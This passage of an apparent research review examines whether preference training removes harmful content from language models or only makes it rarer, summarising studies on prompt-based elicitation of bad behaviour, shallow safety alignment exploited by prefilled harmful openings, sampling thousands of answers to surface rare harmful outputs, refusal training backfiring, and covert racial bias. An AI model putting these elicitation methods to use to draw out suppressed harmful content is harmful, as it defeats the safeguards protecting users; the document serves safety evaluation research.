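Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has seen any prompt. The component must have an average score below some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. It must also be distinguishable from the well-behaved one, meaning that the KL divergence between them is, on average, more than some amount d for each further sentence. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, but this has nothing to do with the β in RLHF.)

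Wolf and colleagues prove that for any such model with α above zero, there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model comes within any chosen margin ε of γ, or falls below it. A prompt acts as evidence about which component a text comes from, so it can shift weight from one to the other, just as evidence shifts a Bayesian prior. The length at which the theorem guarantees this, in sentences, is

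(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the component ten times rarer adds just 2.3/d to the guaranteed length. Based on experiments with Llama models, the team suggest values of 5 to 20 for d and 18 to 30 for log(1/α), which would put α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even at d = 5, the tenfold reduction would add less than half a sentence. Training that only makes a behaviour rarer would therefore do much more to prevent it when users ask ordinary questions than when they look for prompts that still produce it.

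The theorem assumes that an ill-behaved component survives training, so it cannot show that preference training only redirects probability. Wolf and colleagues note that any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part. The theorem also requires the worse part to behave badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the better part sentence after sentence, which is a much stronger assumption. If training had broken up whatever produced the behaviour, there might be no such part. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the distributions of real models decompose this way.

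Their experiments don't settle it either. There is no known way to extract a component from a model, so the team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. When both models received text typical of the stand-in, the original's distribution approached the stand-in's within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But a model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt, and the team didn't measure how much of the effect came from that by testing a model that had never seen such text in training. They ran the same test on the pretrained model and estimated a value of d about a fifth of the RLHF model's. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would make it easier to elicit with a prompt.

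### How real training departs from the optimum

The formula for the optimum assumes that training can reach any distribution over answers, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a model with a given set of parameters may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what can happen then, in an experiment with eight randomly generated base models of a very simple kind. Training pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100%, but the variety of outputs collapsed, and answers with equal rewards did not keep their old ratios. The trained models ended up further from the ideal distribution than models of the same kind computed for comparison.

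Larger models show similar departures from the optimum. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At the optimum, no correct answer should lose probability, since no answer has a higher reward. The paper compared one model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with the model it was trained from, giving both up to thousands of attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original solved at least once. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of questions with one attempt at each, and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

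Some of those losses could be due to chance in sampling, and the formula applies to the prompts used in training, which may not have included these questions. But on the lost mathematics questions that Wu and colleagues examined further, the trained model also gave lower probability to reasoning written by two other AI models. If training can make correct answers less likely when nobody meant to suppress them, we cannot rely on the optimum to guarantee that harmful content survives. These results concern outputs, so they don't show whether the parameters have lost the ability to produce those answers.

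The KL penalty may also be weaker than its nominal β suggests, because some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, training against k successive reference models is equivalent to dividing β by k. In the poison example, a second round at β = 1 would lower the probability of the harmful answer from 0.015 to 0.00007, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. In the paper's experiments, replacing the reference model matched lowering β on the reward the model was trained to earn but did better on the true reward, so the equivalence is only partial.

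Without a KL penalty, the target probability of a harmful answer is exactly zero, because only top-scoring answers keep any probability. Even that target doesn't require removal, because a filter that discards every harmful draft would also meet it. Harmful examples also become rarer as their probability falls, since a model that learns from its own answers encounters a harmful one only when it writes one. At a probability of 0.00007, it would write about two in 31,000 attempts, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. Two examples would do very little to change whatever structure remains.

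DPO can also miss the optimum, although Zhao and others derive it from the same formula. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a dispreferred answer widens. If every pair in the data has only one label, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and β no longer limits the gap. The loss also does not determine where the lost probability goes, and some of it can end up on answers outside the pair, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

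All these results describe distributions over answers, but very different parameters can produce the same distribution, as with the bilingual model of Lee, Foote and colleagues. Even a complete theory of output probabilities would not have predicted how quickly that model relearned Korean.

### What a non-zero probability shows

It is tempting to infer that content survives from the fact that its probability never reaches zero. But this is true of every language model, whatever its training. The last step in computing next-token probabilities is a function called softmax, which turns the score s of each token into

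probability of the token = e^s / (sum of e^s over all tokens in the vocabulary)

Since e^s is positive for any finite score s, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every finite text, as Wu and colleagues point out. This includes texts unrelated to anything the model has learned. Even a model that has learned nothing, and gives equal probability to each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, would assign any particular 20-token passage a probability of about 10^−102.

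For the same reason, we learn little about RLHF from the claim that it leaves every answer possible. The ratios between answers' probabilities are more informative. If an RLHF-trained model gives an accurate recipe three times the probability of a botched one, and a control model never exposed to the recipe gives both the same probability, the trained model has kept some knowledge of the recipe, even if both probabilities are tiny. The α in Wolf and colleagues' theorem needs a similar comparison. With a small enough α, one might describe even a model that never learned a behaviour as containing a trace of it, but the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour would then be so long that it could teach the behaviour from scratch.

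A probability of exactly zero also doesn't show that content has been removed from the model. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens at each step, which gives all other tokens a probability of zero. If the first token of a harmful answer falls below the cut-off, users will never see that answer, even though the program hasn't changed the model's parameters.

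## Measured output probabilities before and after training

With an open model, researchers can read the next-token probabilities directly, without sampling. They give the same text to the base model and the trained model and see where the probabilities differ.

### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, with its base model on 1,000 examples. The chat model wrote each answer by always choosing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's chosen token. On average, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In one answer, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's weight and length. The tokens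 whose ranking differed most between the models were words of manner or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The two models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on.

Changes at a few positions can still greatly alter the probability of a whole answer. In a 300-token answer, the 7.8% of positions that changed is about 23 positions. If training made the chosen token ten times more probable at each of them, the whole answer would become 10^23 times more probable.

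The bigger problem for the question of removal is that the chat model wrote the text. The comparison shows that the base model can already produce most of what the chat model writes, but testing for removal requires checking whether the chat model can still produce what the base model writes. Another result from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues has the same limitation. They put a few example answers in a base model's prompt and got answers about as good as those of some trained models. The base model evidently had the polite, cautious behaviour available, but this result doesn't show what happened to its other behaviours.

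Later studies found similar proportions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same method on models trained for reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions kept the same first choice and 5.5% shifted substantially. After GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train reasoning models, far fewer positions shifted. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and trained models disagree most where the base model is uncertain.

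*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared whole distributions instead of ranks, using Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the version trained without a KL penalty had almost the same distribution as the base model at more than 83% of positions, and the other version did at more than 98%. Where the distributions differed, training had mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

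The team also tested how much the changed positions mattered. When they replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation, the base model's accuracy rose towards the trained model's. A similarly small number of base-model tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. So most of the trained model's advantage came from a few token choices, and the base model could generate the remaining tokens itself. This is good evidence of redirection for mathematical reasoning, but the training rewarded correct answers and had no unwanted content to suppress.

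### Harmful answers, token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful text. They generated harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, then measured the KL divergence between the two versions of each model at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, which fits the argument of Lyu and colleagues that later tokens contribute little to the gradient.

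The opening words of an answer strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with a short apology and refusal. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that had changed only its first few words could therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training. The trained models almost never produced harmful content from the start of an answer, but they did so more than half the time once a harmful answer was under way.

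Training had not stopped the model from producing those answers. The result is weaker evidence that the model retained the underlying knowledge, because GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness, not accuracy, and the opening had already supplied some of the content. A model never trained on that content might also continue such an answer by inventing details.

Bach and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. These numbers put a limit on what training can have removed. If the base model gives a token probability p and the trained model gives it zero, the KL divergence at that position is at least

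−log(1 − p)

A divergence of 0.5 therefore means that the trained model has not completely lost any token to which the base model gives more than about 39%. But completely losing a token to which the base model gives 0.1% adds only about 0.001 to the divergence, too little to notice in an average. Low divergence late in an answer therefore shows that the trained model keeps the obvious continuations. It is much weaker evidence that the model keeps a rare technical detail, especially as most words in a harmful answer are ordinary ones.

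Bach and colleagues also listed the tokens that the base model favoured most strongly over the trained model in harmful contexts. Most were line breaks, punctuation, an end marker and common words, with few explicitly harmful terms. They interpret these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training. However, these are tokens that training made less probable, so the list could equally show that training lowered the probability of formatting tokens more than that of dangerous words. For part of this analysis, they compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 Instruct model, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

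### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so training can act in more places than the opening of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a user's intent and then state a decision. The versions with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then differed little in the text that followed. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports an exception, a safety-trained reasoning model whose output probabilities stayed far from the base model's throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety prompts, but close to them on general prompts. Removing unwanted content would produce a lasting difference like this, but so would a persistent tendency to write cautiously.

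Other reasoning models seem to settle early on whether to refuse, even though they go on to write what looks like deliberation. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain of thought short at several points and sampled eight final answers from each point. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction that were refusals, so an even split gives 1 and full agreement gives 0. After 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95-to-5 split. A probe could also predict the outcome fairly well from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token.

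Ri and colleagues then compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. In these models, as in the older chat models, a small early part of the text largely determines whether harmful content appears. A long chain of thought before a refusal is therefore poor evidence that safety training affected more than that early part.

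### When probability goes to the wrong answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers gain probability when DPO lowers the probability of even the preferred answer, an effect called likelihood displacement.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt, which asked a model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred word, DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and words meaning yes again became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised that of other words, including "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

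A language model scores each possible next token by applying that token's own list of weights to the model's last internal state. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes this state in the direction of the weights for "No" minus the weights for "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what makes them negative, and the remainder can point towards a quite different word.

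Suppose each token had just two weights, the first for agreement and the second for being an everyday reply. Subtracting the weights for "Never" from those for "No" gives (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 0) = (0.5, 1). Moving the state one unit along this direction changes each token's score by the amount in the third column.

| Token | Weights | Change in score per unit | Probability before | After 2 units | After 4 units |
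|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| No | (−1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

This training succeeds by DPO's measure, because it raises "No" from 8.5 times as probable as "Never" to more than 1,000 times as probable, but the model now usually says "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove the general relation for a simplified model whose internal states training can adjust freely. In real models, they find that similarity between the internal states of two longer answers predicts displacement.

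The same effect can cause refusal training to lower refusal rates. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two answers per prompt. If only one was a refusal, it was marked as preferred, but in over 70% of pairs both were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, as measured from the model's internal states, prevented the drop.

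Refusal rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of two refusals. This is some of the better output-based evidence for redirection, because those pairs contained no compliant answer to copy, so the tendency to comply must have come from something already in the model. However, the researchers counted refusals, and an answer that doesn't refuse may contain little dangerous knowledge.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related "squeezing effect" to explain why running DPO for too long on answers from other sources makes even the preferred answers less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the effect as training that lowers the probability of every answer except the one the model is most confident in. The softmax function causes this. When a training step lowers one token's score, it raises each other token's score in proportion to its own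 current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest rise.

For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training pushes C down. One step of size 1 changes their scores by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.783, 0.215 and 0.002. Most of A's gain comes from B, which loses about 0.075, because C had only 0.01 to lose. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which offsets this effect where both answers have the same preceding words, but much of the offset disappears once the answers diverge. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon and proposes a different optimisation method to reduce it.

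An answer can therefore become rare because another answer was more probable before training. If the most probable answer is a refusal, squeezing will make the model look safer without changing the knowledge behind the harmful answers.

### Toxicity that hardly falls

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured whether training reduced toxic output at all. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO. Each model continued about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text, five times each. An automatic detector scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and they averaged the openings' highest scores.

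Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the training data. A detector scored 5.7% of the preferred answers above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, and PPO and DPO had only a modest difference in toxicity between preferred and rejected answers to learn from.

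This doesn't contradict the 25% drop that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT when they asked for respectful answers. They used other data and a much larger model, and the worst of five continuations can stay equally toxic while the average improves. But it does mean that the name RLHF doesn't guarantee even redirection. Another measure got worse: the models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The team suspects that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. (Overt agreement of this kind is easier to detect than covert bias, which needs indirect tests.)

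### Very rare outputs

Standard safety tests sample one or a few answers per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, using five safety-trained models. The table shows the share of requests for which a judge model found at least one harmful answer.

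| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, only about one in 50,000 even if every harmful answer found in that model were a mistake. At that rate, mistakes could produce at least one "harmful" answer for about 18% of requests to any model, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on all models' answers.

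Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B perform similarly on the usual test, but after training, ordinary sampling can still produce much more harmful content from Llama-3.1-8B. For most requests to Olmo-3-7B, 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the probability of a harmful answer to each of those requests is below about 0.03%. It could be far lower, or the content could be gone.

Sampling soon becomes too expensive for smaller probabilities, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful content more often, then corrected for the modification by weighting each harmful answer by

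probability under the original model / probability under the copy

If the copy writes an answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to the scale of real use. They wrote many requests for information about dangerous substances and measured how likely each was to get that information from Anthropic models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some requests that the models usually refused occasionally produced useful instructions. The highest probability among the requests also followed a regular pattern, rising as the number of requests grew. For example, if the highest probability is 10^−6 among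 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Under their formula, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the highest probability among 100,000 would be about 1.7%. When the team used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Work on even rarer outputs still uses small models, because researchers need reliable probabilities to check their estimates against. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random inputs to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the top choice. They used about four billion samples per case to measure the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from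 the models' internal states, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improved the extrapolation method and found that the best method depends on whether underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, then corrected for the change. In their most verifiable tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below one in 10 million. Their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters.

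These studies measure how rare an output is, but none includes a control model that was never exposed to the content, so they can't show how much of a small probability reflects retained content. The control hardly matters for some content, such as long passages of training text, because a model that had never seen such a passage would almost never write it word for word. Huang notes in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* that researchers have found that chat models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text after preference training.

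### Low probabilities from an unchanged model

Output probabilities are much harder to interpret when harmful content stays improbable even deep into an answer. Qi and colleagues produced this result by training a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The training made the model more robust and increased its divergence from the base model at later tokens. The probabilities alone don't show whether the model had lost the harmful content or learned to avoid producing it.

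Bach and colleagues achieved a similar result without changing any parameters. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, a program compared its token scores with the base model's and penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more. In tests where a harmful answer had already begun, the rate of harmful completions fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The KL divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start and was still about 6 at the twentieth token. Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed. The harmful content seemed to be gone from the system's outputs throughout the answer, but switching off the penalty would restore the old probabilities.

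In this case, a separate program performed the suppression. In a disconnected model, the later layers would perform it instead, and the output probabilities could look the same.

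## Indirect tests of behaviour

In preference training, people can only rate what they see. A rater will mark down an answer that states a racial stereotype. But if the same stereotype makes a model rank one job applicant slightly below another, a rater who sees a single ranking cannot detect it. Training that only redirects probability should therefore make the model state the stereotype less often but leave its hidden influence roughly unchanged, while training that removes the stereotype should reduce both. Researchers test this by measuring an association without asking the model about it.

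### Judging speakers by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. For their version, called matched-guise probing, they took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". The researchers put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability that language models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word.

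Each adjective then gets an association score:

average over pairs of log( P(adjective after the AAE version) / P(adjective after the standard version) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Training that made "lazy" ten times less likely after both versions would leave the score at 0.69. Because a general drop in the probability of insults doesn't affect the measure, it is well suited to looking for associations that training has only covered up.

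The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933 to 1969 in which American students picked words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The associations affected decisions too. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

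Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with such feedback. They took the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and looked up how favourably people rate them, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rating rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used African American English without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within the variation between prompts.

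The comparison used only nine prompts, and results varied enough across them that the true covert change could be anything from a worsening of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.5. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback. Still, the covert stereotypes improved much less than the overt ones, if they improved at all.

Another worry is that the test measures how familiar a model is with the dialect. Training data contains less AAE than standard English, and models might associate any unusual text with negative traits. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing random noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could explain the results. Larger models also predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes,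 whereas unfamiliarity would produce the opposite pattern. These checks answer most of the objection, but all the texts were tweets, and people rarely write to a chatbot or an employer the way they tweet.

### One stereotype or two

A harder problem is that the overt and covert stereotypes may have different sources. Hofmann and colleagues call covert stereotypes a fundamentally different kind of bias. In their data, the overt stereotypes resembled those Americans expressed in 2012, while the covert ones resembled those from the 1930s. The gap also existed before human feedback, since GPT-3 scored 0.22 on one measure and −1.15 on the other. If a model stores the two separately, RLHF could have removed the overt stereotype completely without changing the covert one, and the covert test would give the same result as if RLHF had only redirected probability.

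This is a real possibility because, as Hofmann and colleagues note, common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If a stereotype remains after training on such data, that doesn't show it would survive training meant to remove it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are themselves biased against African American Language, so training may even reinforce the stereotype.

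The covert results are therefore good evidence that RLHF doesn't remove racial stereotypes from a model in general, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the specific associations it targets.

### Measuring both kinds before and after training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the preference training themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed between two models. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the same Anthropic preference data that Li and colleagues used in their toxicity tests. They used DPO, ORPO (which also learns directly from pairs of answers but needs no reference model) and RLOO (a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model to score several answers to each prompt). They then ran matched-guise tests. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with explicit racial labels.

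For each model, the team plotted every personality trait's association score against its favourability. An unbiased model would give a flat line at zero. On the covert test, Llama 3's curve was U-shaped because the model associated very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with standard English. The curve kept this general shape after all three kinds of training, while the overt curves moved more.

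The changes in the scores themselves are more mixed. The table gives the average change after DPO, with the standard deviation across traits.

| Test | Change in association score |
|---|---|
| Covert, paired tweets | +0.175 ± 0.031 |
| Covert, unpaired tweets | −0.026 ± 0.201 |
| Overt, racial labels | −0.365 ± 0.232 |

On the paired tweets, DPO made nearly every trait about 19% more probable after AAE text relative to standard text. This moved the curve up but hardly changed which traits the model associated with which dialect. On unpaired tweets, where the AAE and standard texts have different content, the changes varied between traits almost as much as the changes in overt associations did. The claim that covert associations barely change therefore relies mostly on the paired tweets and the shape of the fitted curves.

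After this training, the traits most strongly associated with African Americans in the overt test were still unfavourable on average in every model that Barnhart and colleagues tested. The overt measurements are also noisy, because there are few explicit racial labels to test with. When the team put supervised fine-tuning before DPO, as developers usually do, the average changes shrank to 0.053 on the paired tweets and −0.032 on the overt test. The team describes this as fine-tuning "calcifying" the biases, but it applied to both covert and overt bias.

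The team also tried training for three times as long, using two other preference datasets, and starting from a different base model, Mistral 7B. None of this changed the covert pattern much. One experiment partly addressed the objection that training never covers dialect. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate about 75,000 examples from the preference data into AAE and trained on those. Traits in general became more associated with AAE, but the overall pattern persisted. However, these examples only exposed the model to the dialect without rewarding it for judging speakers of both dialects alike.

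The study is a weak test of whether preference training *can* remove such associations, because none of the preference data was about covert bias and the team trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and adjusts a small set of added ones. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct had far more post-training, and its covert curve on the paired tweets was possibly the flattest of all. The whole curve was also below zero, which means the model associated most traits with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods alter biases substantially only by introducing new ones. But a flatter curve means a weaker link between dialect and how favourable a trait is, so heavier training may have changed the covert associations.

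### Word-association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not report. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys as quickly as they can, and the test measures their reaction times. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured word choices instead. They gave a model a list of words and two group names, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, and in most cases found strong bias in models that seemed unbiased when asked directly.

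The score adds the share of words in each group that the model pairs stereotypically, then subtracts one. Suppose a list contains eight career words and eight family words. If a model puts a man's name after seven of the career words and a woman's name after six of the family words, its score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1, or about 0.63. Random pairing would give zero on average, and writing the man's name every time would give exactly zero.

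The format itself can make a model look biased, because the model has to choose a name for every word. If a model gives one name a probability of 51% and the other 49%, a program that always takes the more probable name will pick the first every time, and a tiny difference will look like total bias. Matched-guise probing avoids this problem by comparing probabilities, but it also measures words that the model might never write if it could answer freely.

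Open-ended prompts give different results. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with instruction or preference training did. The prompts didn't ask about prejudice, so training evidently affects more than answers to direct questions. However, raters can see a hostile sentence about another group and mark it down, so this bias is less hidden than a link between a dialect and a job.

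### When "black" means a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment made one implicit bias stronger. The study compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The implicit prompts asked it to pair the same words itself. The share of biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the Instruct model. On the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

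The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the association became stronger. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, and 49.6% on the explicit prompts is about what random answers would give. Suppose the base model had the same leaning as the Instruct model, but did the pairing task properly on only 34% of the prompts and answered the rest at random. Its score would be 0.34 × 91.4 + 0.66 × 50, or 64.1%. Post-training would then have taught the model to do the task, which would have revealed an association it already had. The researchers also took the most probable answer every time, which can exaggerate a slight preference.

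It is also unclear whether the test measures racial bias. When a prefix marked "black" and "white" as colours, the Instruct model's score was 93.6%, almost the same as before. English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good, and a model could learn these without learning a racial stereotype. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable for judging harm to users, but meeting it doesn't show that a racial stereotype survived training.

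Their explanation is that the aligned model fails to represent race when the context is ambiguous, so nothing triggers the caution it learned. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They copied the state at "black" or "white" in a pairing task into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or colour. Their score is how much more the patch raised the probability of "color" than of "race", so a positive score means that the model treats the word more as a colour.

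| Words in the pairing task | Instruct model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", marked as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially typical names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The Instruct model's results fit the explanation well. It treats the ambiguous words like colours, but it still represents race when names make it clear. Sun and colleagues take the base model's near-zero scores to mean that it represents both meanings about equally. But its scores are also close to zero for names and for words explicitly marked as colours, where there is little ambiguity. The test may not work well in the base model, and if so, it can't show that alignment weakened anything. A second method, which has a model describe its own internal states in words, produced 74.4% fewer descriptions about race in the aligned model than in the base model. This supports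 the explanation, but the result also depends on how well each model follows the instruction to describe its states.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers replaced the states for "black" and "white" in Llama 3 8B Instruct with states from a text that was clearly about race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that use the two words as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%. Some of those examples discussed racial disparities, so the model may have learned caution as well as the racial reading. Replacing the states avoids this problem, but the rate of biased pairings stayed well above 50%.

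These results complicate the idea that RLHF makes a model's answers polite but leaves its old associations intact. If Sun and colleagues are right, training changed how the model interprets a word in its early layers, well before it chooses an output. Tam, by contrast, found that Llama 3.1 still represents partisan structure internally. Training did not remove the representation of race either, since the aligned model represents race clearly when it sees a racially typical name. The 8B model is also an awkward test of whether polite answers hide bias, because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts even after Meta's post-training.

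### Newer models and reasoning

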